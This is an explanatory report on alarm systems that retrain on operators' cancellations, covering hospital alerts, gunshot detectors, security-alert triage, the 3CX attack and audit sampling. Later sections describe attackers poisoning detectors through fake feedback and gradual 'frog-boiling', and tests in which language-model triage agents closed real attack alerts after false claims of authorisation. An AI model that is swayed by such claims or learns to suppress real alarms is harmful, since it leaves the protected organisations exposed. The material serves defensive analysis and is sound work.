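Colacci, Adam and colleagues, in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, began with CHARTwatch, which has run at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. According to *From compute to care*, the system checks the records of patients on the general medical wards every hour and pages the doctors and the nurse in charge about those at high risk. Colacci and colleagues followed 100 consecutive alerts, asked the clinicians about each one and reviewed the patients' charts. The clinicians had already expected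 the deterioration in 36 cases, agreed with the alert in another 30 and disagreed in 34. They were more likely to act when they agreed.

The researchers then evaluated the effects of retraining under a range of assumptions. The assumption closest to CHARTwatch was that 10% of correct alerts saved the patient. In that case, a single retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, although the losses added up over repeated retraining. Removing patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate from the training data might reduce these losses.

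Vaid and colleagues had found that AUC fell by 9.5%, from 0.82 to 0.74, when only 5% of correct warnings saved a patient. Their estimate is about five times as large, at half the rate of successful treatment. The models, patients and assumptions all differed, so neither figure is a good predictor for another hospital. Changes in AUC also don't show whether a hospital would get more false alarms or more misses.

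In the training data, a successful treatment looks just like a mistaken cancellation. In both cases the alarm was correct, but the event is labeled as if nothing was wrong.

| | What the model flags | What happens next | Label | Is the label true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling alarm (Adam and colleagues) | A patient who would survive | Doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies | Died | Yes, but the alarm caused the death |
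| Successful treatment (Vaid, Colacci and their colleagues) | A patient who would die | Treatment saves the patient | Survived | Yes, but only because of the alarm |
| Mistaken cancellation | A theft | The operator cancels and the thief keeps the files | False alarm | No |

The resemblance between hospital warnings and theft alarms ends once they stop, because the hospital still records every death, but the thefts may leave no record at all. Suppose 100 similar patients arrive each month, and 40 of them would die without a warning. Warnings save half of those, so the hospital records 20 deaths and the model estimates the risk at 20%. If the threshold for a warning is 25%, the warnings stop, and 40 patients die the next month, 20 more than if the warnings had continued. The model now has data on 60 deaths among 200 patients, so its estimate rises to 30% and the warnings start again.

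Clinicians at St. Michael's disagreed with 34 alerts, but these don't count as cancellations in this report's sense, because a retrained model would learn from what happened to the patient. If a doctor dismisses an alert and the patient deteriorates, the hospital still records the deterioration, and the model would use that as its label. The record would be much worse if the hospital used the doctor's opinion as the label.

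The remedies also differ, because somebody can look up whether a cancellation was mistaken, as long as the company has kept the logs, but nobody can find out whether a treated patient would have died without the alarm. Researchers have to estimate that. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* estimates it from two quantities, the added chance that an alert leads to treatment and the chance that the treatment works. If an alert makes treatment 50 percentage points more likely and the treatment saves one patient in ten, the alert prevents about 5% of the deaths it correctly predicts.

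### San Jose's gunshot detectors

In February 2023, San Jose, California, began testing microphones from Flock Safety that listen for gunfire and alert the police. The city later published how many of the alerts were correct. It appeared to be the only US city that required its police to do this, according to Wired's *The Mystery of AI Gunshot-Detection Accuracy Is Finally Unraveling* (2024). Flock recalibrated the sensors in July 2023.

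| | First four months | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed gunfire | 50% | 81% |
| Confirmed false alarm | 34% | 7% |
| Undetermined | 16% | 12% |

The undetermined alerts can't account for all of the improvement, because precision would still have risen from 66% to 81% even if all of them had been gunfire in the first period and none in the second. But the numbers of shootings and fireworks may have differed between the two periods, which would also affect precision.

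All the percentages that Wired gives are shares of alerts, so they don't count gunfire that raised no alert. Very different changes could lie behind them. Suppose there were 200 shootings in each period, and leave the undetermined alerts aside:

| | Before | After, if only false alarms fell | After, if detections also halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts for gunfire | 162 | 162 | 81 |
| Alerts for other sounds | 162 | 38 | 19 |
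| Precision | 50% | 81% | 81% |
| Recall | 81% | 81% | 40.5% |

The invented numbers in the last two columns produce the same precision, but in the last column the police never hear about 119 of the 200 shootings. To tell these two cases apart, the city would need evidence of gunfire that doesn't depend on the sensors, such as emergency calls, shell casings or hospital records of gunshot wounds. Wired doesn't report that Flock used the police's findings to recalibrate the sensors, so this may not be a case of learning from cancellations. A vendor that did learn from them could report the same improvement, also without showing how many shootings its sensors missed.

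### From a cancellation to a missed event

None of the studies in this section tracks real cancellations through an update and then identifies real events that the updated system missed. The SigmaHQ study comes closest to observing the tuning itself, but it includes no attacks. The hospital simulations use data from real patients but invent the responses to the alarms. Colacci and colleagues observed the responses but only simulated the retraining.

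In six months at Sophos, AACT missed two security events because operators had mislabelled alarms. This is still the most direct field evidence, and it suggests that such misses are rare there. But neither this count nor AACT's miss rate includes attacks that the operators didn't recognise.

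## Real threats that resemble earlier false alarms

Operators are most likely to overlook an attack when it resembles the harmless activity that sets off the alarms they cancel every day. A classifier trained on those cancellations will probably miss it too. Such an attack is a look-alike, a real event whose recorded features match those of earlier false alarms.

Some real events are inseparable from earlier false alarms because the system records exactly the same features for both, so no classifier using those features can tell them apart. Others are separable because the recorded features differ, but the model has learned to ignore the difference. Labelled examples of real events can train a model to detect the separable ones, but recognising the inseparable ones takes information that the model doesn't have.

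### When the records are identical

In the backup example, the detector used five yes-or-no features, and the theft gave the same five answers as the company's nightly backup. Whatever weights the detector learns, it has to give both uploads the same score. The best it can do is estimate what share of the uploads with these five answers are thefts. Bayes' rule gives that share:

**P(real | *x*) = P(*x* | real) × P(real) / [P(*x* | real) × P(real) + P(*x* | harmless) × P(harmless)]**

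Here *x* stands for the five answers. Suppose the company has 1,000 large uploads a year and 20 of them are thefts, so P(real) is 2%. One of the 20 thefts has the features *x*, so P(*x* | real) is 5%. The 365 backups also have them, so P(*x* | harmless) is 365 out of the 980 harmless uploads, or about 37%. The top of the fraction is 0.001 and the bottom is 0.366, so an upload with these features has a 1 in 366 chance of being a theft, or about 0.27%.

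At a threshold of 1%, the theft raises no alarm. If the company made its backups once a week instead, only 52 harmless events would look like the theft. The probability of theft would then be 1 in 53, or 1.9%, and the same theft would raise an alarm.

In general, a real event with *k* harmless twins has a probability of 1/(1 + *k*). It falls below a threshold *t* when:

***k* > (1 − *t*) / *t***

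| Threshold | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Harmless twins that silence one real event |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 1% | 99 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,000 |

The second column follows from the cost rule, (1 − *t*)/*t* = C_miss/C_false. The detector stops raising alarms when false alarms for all the twins would cost more than missing the one real event. With nightly backups, a year of false alarms costs 365 units and the missed theft costs 99, so under this rule the detector should raise no alarm, even though it misses one theft a year.

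More cancellations can't solve this problem, because they only make the estimate more accurate, and the accurate estimate of 0.27% is below the threshold. A larger model trained on the same five answers would produce the same estimate. Lowering the threshold would restore the alarm for the theft, but also the alarms for all 365 backups.

The operator in the example could tell the theft from a backup because he phoned the IT department. The detector would also need information that distinguishes them, such as the address that received the files. Adding the address as a feature would be enough if the thief used a different one from the backup provider's. If he rented storage from the same provider, the address might match, and the detector would need something else, such as a list of scheduled backup jobs.

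Whether a detector can distinguish an attack from the false alarms it resembles depends on the detector's inputs as well as on the attack. Sometimes the logs contain the difference but the detector loses it by reducing the data to an answer such as "large upload: yes", and sometimes the logs don't contain it at all. Dhananjeyan and U write that the record often contains nothing that separates the harmless case from the attack, and they give this as one reason why people who maintain detection rules add exclusions instead of making the rules more precise.

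### When the model ignores a difference

The Kenwood alert shows how a separable look-alike could arise. The inspector general's investigators found that Omnilert's software had responded to the movement, position and angle of a student's hand. The following scenario is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that it has happened to Omnilert's software.

Suppose a gun detector learns from 300 cancelled alarms, all for students holding phones, snacks or keys in the same hand position. Later a student holds a pistol that way. The camera also picks up a straight, dark edge beyond the fingers, a feature that appears in only 4 of the 300 harmless images.

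| What the model uses | Images that look the same to it | Chance that such an image shows a gun |
|---|---|---|
| Hand position only | 1 gun, 300 harmless objects | 1/301 = 0.33% |
| Hand position and dark edge | 1 gun, 4 harmless objects | 1/5 = 20% |

At a threshold of 1%, the model that uses the edge raises an alarm, and the model that uses only the hand position doesn't. Both models' probabilities follow from Bayes' rule, but the hand-position model wrongly treats 296 images as matches for the gun.

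A model could easily learn to ignore the edge. Before the pistol appears, all 300 images are labeled "false alarm", whether or not they show an edge, so the edge doesn't help predict the labels. Retraining can even teach the model that the edge is harmless, because the four cancelled images that show it lower its weight.

A detector already trained on thousands of gun pictures would be much harder to mislead, because four images would barely change the weight it gives to the shape of a gun. The risk is greater if few of those pictures show a pistol held low and partly hidden by a hand.

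Unlike the theft with five identical answers, this problem can be fixed with the existing cameras. Training the model on pictures of real or imitation guns held in that position, labeled "real", would teach it to use the edge. The alarms are unlikely to supply those pictures, because nobody reviews an image that raises no alarm.

### How often the logs are identical

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* tests whether attacks can leave the same log lines as harmless activity. The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network and sampled 1,247 alarms, 225 of them from attacks. They then hid two details in the log line behind each attack alarm: the time and the process number, which a computer assigns afresh each time a program starts. An alarm counted as an exact duplicate if harmless activity had produced an otherwise identical line.

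Three of the 225 attack alarms, or 1.3%, met this test. All three were among the seven that AIDA, the study's own triage system, wrongly closed. AIDA caught the other 218 attack alarms while sending 18.4% of all alarms to analysts.

AIDA divides the triage among several language-model agents. One gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges the verdict without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. The third agent may close an alarm only if it has positive evidence that the event was harmless, or if the search was complete enough to justify closing it. On average, AIDA queried the logs and related records 4.8 times before closing an alarm and 2.3 times before passing one on.

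Five simpler ways of using the same language model missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alarms. They often treated an empty search as evidence that an alarm was false. When an agent's searches found no records, four of the five methods closed at least 88% of the attack alarms. This is a serious weakness when an attack resembles earlier false alarms, because the evidence of the attack may be in the surrounding activity rather than in the event that raised the alarm.

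All five simpler methods missed two of the three exact duplicates, so at least one method passed the third to an analyst. Surrounding activity may have helped, or the method may have been right by chance.

In a second test, on another simulated network, AIDA caught 19 of about 20 attack alarms among 337 alarms in total. The one it missed was a single request in a sweep, in which an attacker tries many web addresses to see which exist. The first agent searched for that exact address, found only the original alarm and proposed closing it, and the other two agreed. The logs contained the rest of the sweep, which could have distinguished the attack from a false alarm, but none of the agents looked at it.

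The 1.3% figure probably understates the problem for real companies. In the main sample, 220 of the 225 attack alarms came from two rules about failed web requests, and neither rule had raised any harmless alarms. Someone who forwarded every alarm from those two rules and closed all the others would have caught 97.8% of the attack alarms with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA's 96.9%, although choosing the rules takes hindsight. A busy public website also gets failed requests from broken links and mistyped addresses, so more of its attack alarms would resemble harmless ones.

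The test is also so strict that two log lines differing only in a file name don't count as duplicates, though a detector with five yes-or-no features may give them the same score. AIDA had not learned from any cancellations either, so its three misses are examples of ambiguous records, not of a system learning to suppress alarms. The study suggests giving such systems information about the purpose of each account and machine and about approved maintenance and changes. A record of approved changes would distinguish the new backup provider from the thief.

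### Warnings that people suppressed

In March 2023 hackers got malicious code into the desktop app of 3CX, which makes software for business calls over the internet. The altered app had a digital signature, according to *3CX Supply Chain Compromise* (2023), an advisory from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre. Anyone who checked only its name, publisher and signature could not have distinguished it from the genuine app.

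The app behaved differently, however, and SentinelOne (2023), a security company, saw a spike in alarms about that behaviour from 22 March. Its software quarantined the installers by default. Sophos (2023) reported that 3CX customers began to discuss the same day whether the alarms were false. TechTarget reported that forum moderators appeared to treat the problem as SentinelOne's error and told customers to contact that company. In *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*, Goodin (2023) found from the forum thread that 3CX's support team knew about the alarms for a week without acting on them.

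3CX mistook security alerts about a real supply chain attack for false positives. In CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*, chief executive Nick Galea said security products flagged apps like his "quite frequently", so "we didn't take it that seriously". His staff did upload the app to VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus programs, and none flagged it. They checked again a few days later and got the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023).

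The earlier alarms may all have been false, in which case a low initial estimate for this one would be reasonable. The mistake was to treat the clean result as strong evidence. Suppose the antivirus programs would pass 99% of harmless apps but also 95% of new attacks hidden in a signed app. These percentages are invented, but antivirus programs do detect uncatalogued malware less reliably. A clean result then multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95/0.99, or 0.96. A suspicion of 10% would fall only to 9.6%, and repeating the test with the same programs would hardly change it further.

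Fortinet, another security company, says that many organisations took the alarms for false positives and set exceptions in their security software, some of them poorly scoped. According to Elastic (2023), the malicious code waited about seven days after installation before downloading more files. An exception that a customer set on 22 March could therefore have been in force when the attack's next stage began, and a broad one could have hidden that stage as well. Elastic told its users not to create exceptions for these alarms. Neither company says how many attacks the exceptions let through.

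On 29 March the security company CrowdStrike reported the attack and linked it to North Korean hackers. 3CX then acknowledged that antivirus companies had flagged its app and in many cases uninstalled it. 3CX traced the problem to a library bundled with the app.

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 hit a hill about three miles short of the runway at Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Guam's air traffic controllers had a system that warns them when an aircraft is dangerously low. The US Federal Aviation Administration had turned off its warnings within 54 nautical miles of the radar because it produced so many nuisance alerts.

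The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that, without the inhibition, the system would have given a warning about a minute before impact. It attributed the crash mainly to how the crew flew and monitored the approach, and listed the inhibited warnings as a contributing factor. The inhibition covered an area defined by distance from the radar and applied to every aircraft there, however low, so it removed the warning for Flight 801 along with the nuisance alerts.

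In both cases people, not a learning model, suppressed the alarms, and they could find out what they had suppressed. A 3CX customer who read CrowdStrike's report could look up the exception and delete it. If a model had learned to ignore the app from the same decisions, the customer would have had no such entry to delete.

### Exclusions that an attacker can meet

The 3CX hackers hid their attack in a trusted product. Attackers can also exploit alarm suppression by making their activity match an existing exclusion or by getting the system to learn a new one. Ndichu and colleagues warn that sophisticated attackers can exploit the blind spots left by blanket suppression rules. They list robustness against attackers as a persistent gap in alarm-screening research. None of the seven competing surveys they compared, published in 2024 and 2025, covers it.

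To find out how hard it would be to match the exclusions in SigmaHQ's public rules, Dhananjeyan and U classified 5,336 file names and locations that maintainers had added to them over nine years. A program without administrator rights could match 64.1% of these. Most of that share (58.2% of the total) specify only a file's name or the end of its path, which any program can have. The other 5.9% specify a place where ordinary users can save files. A further 33.0% specify a protected system folder, which an attacker can write to only after gaining extra privileges.

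Dhananjeyan and U also recorded how much each value covers:

| | One specific file | A whole folder or other broad pattern |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary program can match it | 50.5% | 12.3% |
| Matching it requires extra privileges | 18.4% | 13.3% |

The remaining 5.5% fall outside these four groups. The riskiest group is the 12.3% (657 values) that are broad and open to any program, and Dhananjeyan and U suggest reviewing those first. They consider the 18.4% that are narrow and protected to be good engineering that maintainers can leave alone.

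The 64.1% figure may overstate how many complete exclusions an ordinary program could meet, because it judges each value separately. For example, in the rule about the Windows file that manages backup copies, some exclusions name a program but also require it to be inside the Windows folder. The figure counts the name as one any program could use, even though not every program could also meet the folder requirement. Maintainers have also since withdrawn some of the exclusions.

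The study doesn't show that anyone has exploited these exclusions. Dhananjeyan and U cite work by Uetz and colleagues as evidence that attackers could. Uetz and colleagues devised ways around widely used detection rules and evaded nearly half of them in a real company's network. That result covers evasion in general, not only evasion through exclusions.

If an exclusion depends only on a program's name, the rule can't distinguish the genuine program from an attacker's program with the same name. Specifying the program's full path distinguishes them if the attacker can't write to that location. One SigmaHQ maintainer, without prompting, replaced three of five exclusions based on bare file names with full paths and removed the other two. Checking the digital signature can also distinguish the programs, but the malicious software in the 3CX attack passed that check.

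### Teaching the system to stay silent

An attacker who can't match an existing exclusion might try to create one by setting off harmless alarms until operators or the system suppress alarms of that kind. This can work even if operators correctly cancel every harmless alarm. A later attack that produces the same recorded features may then be suppressed too.

Confirmed thefts help protect a system against this. In the upload example, the estimate was (1 + *s*)/(10 + *n*), where *n* is the number of alarms and *s* the number that operators have confirmed. For a new group of events with no confirmed thefts, the estimate falls below 1% after 91 cancellations. For a group with 1,000 alarms and 20 confirmed thefts, the estimate is 21/1,010, or 2.1%, and it would take another 1,091 cancellations to bring it below 1%. Each confirmed theft adds 99 to the number of cancellations needed to silence a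 group's alarms, so alarms for rare threats, which have few confirmed cases, are the easiest to silence.

A system can limit the effect by counting only a few cancellations from any one source. If it counts at most ten from each account, 1,091 false alarms from one account lower the estimate only to 21/1,020, which is still 2.1%. The attacker would need many accounts to lower it further. The cap also slows learning about legitimate activity. The nightly backup always uses the same account, so it would keep raising alarms for longer.

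A sudden flood of alarms may attract attention. An attacker would need to trigger far fewer alarms if they could persuade the operator to cancel one raised by a real attack. Canale's tests show that this can work, since language models closed attack alerts after receiving false claims of authorisation. The stored label is then wrong as well as misleading, because it records a real attack as a false alarm.

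With email, a spammer can also act as the operator. Mail services learn from recipients who mark messages as "spam" or "not spam", and a spammer can open accounts, send spam to them and mark it as "not spam". Suppose 100 genuine recipients mark a message as "spam" and the spammer's 900 accounts mark it as "not spam". If every report counts equally, spam reports make up only 10% of the total, and the filter may start letting the message through.

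The mail service can give more weight to accounts with a long record of accurate reports. If each of the sender's 900 new accounts counts for a hundredth of an established one, they add up to 9 reports against 100 from established accounts, and "spam" has 92% of the weight. But genuine new users would also have little influence, and a patient sender could build a good record by accurately reporting other people's spam.

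An outsider can't normally cancel alarms in a security operations centre, so this form of manipulation requires a dishonest operator or a stolen operator account. It could also affect other customers if the system shares what it learns between them, as AACT does to a limited extent.

### Moving the boundary of normal

Some detectors learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm for anything far enough from it. Because normal activity changes over time, engineers keep retraining these detectors on recent events. An attacker can exploit this by starting with slightly unusual activity and moving towards the full attack in small steps. Each step raises no alarm, so the detector learns to treat it as normal, and the next step looks only slightly unusual.

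An attacker can increase the size of uploads gradually so that a detector learns each new size as normal, which security researchers call "frog-boiling". If the detector accepts anything up to 20% larger than the largest upload it has recently learned as normal, seven increases of 20% would multiply the accepted size by about 3.6. No operator has to cancel an alarm for this to happen, because the detector labels an upload as normal whenever it raises no alarm.

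Dey, Velay and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial vs behavioural-based defensive AI with joint, continual and active learning*, describe an Airbus design that tries to prevent this while still learning from recent events. It links related events into a graph and judges them together, because steps that look minor on their own can be suspicious in combination. Before raising an alarm, it compares the graph with stored false positives and, if they are similar enough, drops the graph without notifying anyone.

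That filter could also miss a real threat that resembles an earlier false alarm, so it matters what goes into the store. In the Airbus design, an analyst sends real attacks to the security operations centre, puts false positives in the store, and puts dangerous but authorised behaviour, such as an administrator's work, in a separate store. A plain "false alarm" label would not distinguish false positives from authorised activity.

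Dey and colleagues also keep a random sample of past normal events. The detector trains on this sample along with new events, so recent activity can't quickly replace what it learned before, and engineers can use the sample to rebuild the model if someone has corrupted it. But the sample comes from events with low anomaly scores, and small steps towards an attack have low scores too, so the sample engineers use to rebuild the model could include some of those steps.

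To test the defence, Dey and colleagues designed a scenario in which an automated attacker tries to gradually corrupt the detector's picture of normal behaviour while the detector keeps learning. When they described the attacker, they had so far partly automated two of the seven phases into which they divide a cyberattack, and they carried out the rest by hand.

Dey and colleagues rely mainly on the analyst to counter frog-boiling, but the analyst can judge only the graphs that the system presents. If the attacker's steps are small enough that no graph stands out, the analyst never sees them. Dey and colleagues also plan to look into labelling alerts automatically to reduce the analyst's workload. If a model that had learned from the same events as the detector produced those labels, an attacker who had misled the detector might mislead the labelling too.

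## Checking cancellations and silenced events

A company that trains its alarm classifier on operator cancellations usually doesn't know how many of the cancelled alarms were real, or how many real events raised no alarm. Finding out requires evidence beyond the cancellations themselves, and gathering it takes time that operators could have spent on new alarms.

### Asking for a reason

The easiest safeguard is to replace the "cancel" button with a short list of reasons, each with its own effect on training. The system would then stop storing authorised activity, threats a colleague has already stopped and alarms nobody could investigate under the single label "false alarm".

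Alahmadi et al. and Yang et al. both recommend distinctions like these. They base the advice on interviews and counts of past alerts, so it isn't known how many missed attacks the categories would prevent. If choosing a reason takes five seconds, doing so for 1,000 cancellations takes about 83 minutes. Operators in a hurry may pick the first reason listed. Since analysts often can't explain even their correct decisions, the list also needs a "don't know" option that they can choose without being penalized.

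Requiring operators to give a reason for each cancellation doesn't help when they are sincerely wrong. An operator who mistakes data theft for the nightly backup will choose "authorised activity", and the wrong label will look better documented than it would without a reason.

### Waiting for other evidence

A system can also hold back the label until evidence arrives that doesn't depend on the operator, such as a record of an approved change or a customer's report of stolen files. Breast cancer screening shows how much late evidence can add. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 screening examinations in the south of the Netherlands. Screening found 704 cancers, and another 162 were diagnosed before the next round two years later. The programme had therefore found 81% of the cancers, but the figure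 would have been 100% if it had counted only those it detected itself. Some of the 162 may not have been visible on the mammogram, so they may not all be reading errors.

Waiting itself takes little effort, but the harmless alarms continue. Over a 90-day wait, the nightly backup raises 90 more, which take up seven and a half hours at five minutes each.

Choosing a label is harder if the 90 days pass and no evidence arrives. If the system then records "false alarm", every unnoticed theft becomes an example of harmless activity. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) made a similar assumption when estimating how many cancers English screening had missed, by counting women who had not been called back and had no follow-up data as free of cancer. A company can avoid the assumption by requiring positive evidence for both labels, such as the backup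 provider's contract for "false alarm", and leaving other events unlabelled, but many cancelled alarms would then never get a label.

### A second reviewer who can't see the first decision

In the Dutch programme, two radiologists read every mammogram without seeing each other's decisions, and either could call the woman back for more tests. The first readers called back 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers called back another 612 and found 82 more cancers, an increase of 13%. This took 99,013 extra readings, or about 1,200 for each extra cancer, and sent 530 women without cancer for tests. Coolen and colleagues caution that radiologists might read differently if they knew nobody would check after them, so the true benefit could be smaller.

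Radiologists' time made up less than 10% of the €66 cost of an examination. A second review of every alarm would be much harder to staff in a security operations centre, where operators' time is already short. A company could review only the cancelled alarms, but the reviewer would then always know the first decision unless some confirmed alarms were mixed in.

The evidence that hiding the first decision helps is mixed. Cooper and colleagues used records of 1.1 million women at 43 English centres, where the second reader worked without seeing the first decision in 34% of cases. They estimated how often second readers would call back a woman at her first screening:

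| First reader's decision | Second reader can see it | Second reader can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Call back | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| Don't call back | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The first reader's decision to call a woman back influenced second readers, but a decision that she was fine, which is closer to a cancellation, had no noticeable effect on them. Hiding the decision also made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. The centres were not randomly assigned to hide or show the decision, so other differences between them could have affected the comparison. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch study in which screening found 83% of cancers when decisions were hidden and 76% when they were visible. In that study, one reader's suspicion was enough for more tests, whereas the English centres referred disagreements to a third reader or a group.

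Hiding the first reviewer's decision from the second takes very little effort. The breast screening software in England shows the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's opinion. But *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that reporting systems in the United Kingdom let second readers choose to see that opinion, so an alarm company that wants independent reviews would have to remove that option.

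A second reviewer helps less if both reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose operators cancel 20 of every 100 real alarms. If a second reviewer's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both would cancel only four. But if 15 of the 20 look harmless to everyone, both will cancel at least 15. In the exercise by Moosmann and colleagues, nine of the twelve analysts dismissed the disputed alarm, so two picked at random would both have dismissed it 55% of the time.

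### Audit samples

An audit sample is a random selection of cancelled or silenced events that somebody investigates independently. Auditing a sample takes far fewer reviews than checking every cancellation, and the sample can include events that never raised an alarm.

Lawyers use audit samples when they must find the relevant documents for a court case among millions. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 study by Blair and Maron that shows why. Lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but on average they had found 20%. Of the documents they found, 79% were relevant, and Grossman and Cormack warn that people often mistake such high precision for high recall.

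The usual check is an elusion test, in which reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents. The law firm Sidley describes a case in which the sample had to include both documents that matched no search term, which correspond to silenced events, and documents that reviewers had rejected, which correspond to cancelled alarms. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* points out that sampling only what the search discarded can overestimate recall, because it leaves out the relevant documents that people wrongly rejected.

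An auditor rarely checks the same share of each group, so the results need weighting. If the auditor investigates one silenced event in 20, each real one found stands for about 20. In general:

**estimated real events = sum of 1/(sampling probability) over the real events found**

Here is an invented month at one company:

| | Events | Investigated | Real events found | Weight | Estimated real events |
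|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed alarms | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Cancelled alarms | 1,000 | 200 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Silenced events | 10,000 | 500 | 3 | 20 | 60 |

The estimated total is 90 real events. The classifier raised an alarm for 30 of them, a recall of 33%, and the operators confirmed only 20. Without the weights, the company would count 25 real events, find that the classifier raised an alarm for 22 of them, and report a recall of 88%.

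The estimate of 60 is rough because it rests on three discoveries. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 to 175.

Weighting also lets an auditor concentrate on the most informative events. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, did this with 600 X-ray images of bags containing test threats. Airport security officers had missed 12% of such threats, but the researchers took 25% of their sample from the misses to include enough difficult images. They corrected for this when they reported how common each feature was, in effect counting each missed image as 0.48 (12/25) and each detected one as 1.17 (88/75).

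Weighting can't correct for events that had no chance of being selected. If the company deletes the logs of every event that raised no alarm, the audit can't include those events.

### What an audit can miss

Suppose an auditor investigates 300 random events from a silenced group and finds nothing real. If a share π of the group is real, the chance of this is (1 − π)^300. The 95% upper bound is the share at which that chance falls to 5%:

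**π = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.99%**

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* simplifies it to 3/*n* for a sample of *n*, and warns against concluding from "zero events detected" that a treatment doesn't cause the harm. A bound of about 1% still allows about 100 misses among 10,000 silenced events. Lowering the bound to ten misses takes a sample of about 3,000 instead of 300, which at ten minutes per event means 500 hours of work instead of 50.

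Sidley says a typical elusion sample has 1,000 to 2,400 documents, which gives a margin of error of 2 percentage points. That margin is of little use for rare threats. Even if a sample of 2,400 silenced events contained no real ones, the upper bound on the miss rate would be 0.125%, or 1,250 misses among a million silenced events.

Checking a classifier's miss rate is even harder, because only the real events in the sample count towards it. Ndichu and colleagues report that production filters typically have to suppress less than 2% of malicious alarms. By the shortcut, an auditor who finds no wrongly suppressed alarms must have checked about 150 real ones to support the claim that a filter meets this limit. If 1% of alarms are real, a random sample would need about 15,000 alarms to include that many.

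Small continuous audits find real events, but slowly. If 20 of 1,000 silenced events (2%) are real, an auditor who samples 5% of the 1,000 will investigate 50 and, on average, find one real event and miss 19. There is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that the audit finds none. Still, one discovery can be enough to restart the alarms, as in the upload example.

These calculations hold only if the auditor recognises every real event. Grossman and Cormack cite research in which human reviewers found between 25% and 80% of relevant documents, and 59% on average. If an auditor recognises 59% of real events and finds none in a sample of 300, there could still be up to about 170 misses among 10,000, instead of 100. There could be many more if the group consists of attacks that also look harmless to the auditor. An audit therefore needs better evidence than the operator had, such as a phone call to the account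 owner.

Fresh labels from audits can also limit how far a model drifts when it learns from its own output. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, study a model that retrains each round on *m* new examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by its previous version. A system that records every silent event as harmless does something similar. If one round of training adds at most δ to a bias, they prove that the total over all rounds is at most:

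**(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ**

The multiplier is 20 with 50 audited uploads for every 950 that the model labels itself, and 5 with 200 for every 800. If δ is 0.1 percentage points, the share of uploads that the model labels as thefts could drift by 2 points in the first case and half a point in the second. Since 2% of uploads are thefts, a downward drift of 2 points could make the model miss every theft, while a drift of half a point would still let it catch most of them.

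The guarantee requires δ to be small, but δ may not be small for rare threats. A model that gives each upload its most likely label would label every upload harmless, so δ would be 2 points from the start. The proof also assumes that the people's labels are correct.

### Auditing outside the urgent queue

If sampled events go to the operators as alarms, sampling brings back false alarms the company wanted to remove. If the classifier silences 10,000 events a month, sampling 5% of them would add 500 alarms, nearly all of them false.

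But if the company has stored the evidence, an investigator can audit the 500 events over the month without delaying the response to any new alarm. At ten minutes each, the events still take 83 hours, or about half of one person's working time.

One such review took place in the Dutch screening programme, where the staff who take the mammograms also note whether they would call the woman back. A supervising radiologist re-examined all the cases where these staff would have called the woman back but neither of the two radiologists did. This led to tests for another 22 women, six of whom had cancer that both radiologists had overlooked. The review was not a random sample, so it can't show how many cancers everyone missed.

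Reviewing an event later can't stop it, so finding a gun on last week's video can only help catch later ones. Some evidence is also gone by then, since an airport can store a bag's X-ray image but can't keep the bag itself. A company that deletes video after 30 days has to audit it before then. For attacks that do all their damage in minutes, it may still be worth interrupting operators with a small number of sampled alarms in real time.

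### Test threats

Airports use threat image projection to measure how often security officers miss a threat. The system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the officer presses a button to report something suspicious, the system reveals whether it was a test. Because airports know which X-rays contain a test image, they can directly measure the mistaken-cancellation rate for threats of that kind.

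In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They also analysed 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to bring real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item in a covert test.

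Officers found 79% of the real items, which was lower than their score on the test images. Test scores are therefore useful for comparing officers or tracking them over time, but they overstate how many real threats people find. Some test images are recognizable as fake, for example when a bomb lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta and colleagues found a visible fault in about one image in six, but estimated that removing the alignment faults would raise the miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Most of the gap probably has other causes, such as easier threats in the test collection.

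Buser and colleagues also calculated how many tests a fair comparison between officers needs. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between officers and not chance. If a test has reliability *r*, making it *k* times as long gives:

***kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)**

In the first half-year, 93 tests per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. A reliability of 0.9, which is better suited to decisions about one person, required 357 tests, slightly more than the 345 that the average officer saw in six months. By the final half-year, scores had risen so much that nearly every officer was finding nearly everything, so even a reliability of 0.7 required 189 tests. Officers may have improved or learned to recognise the images.

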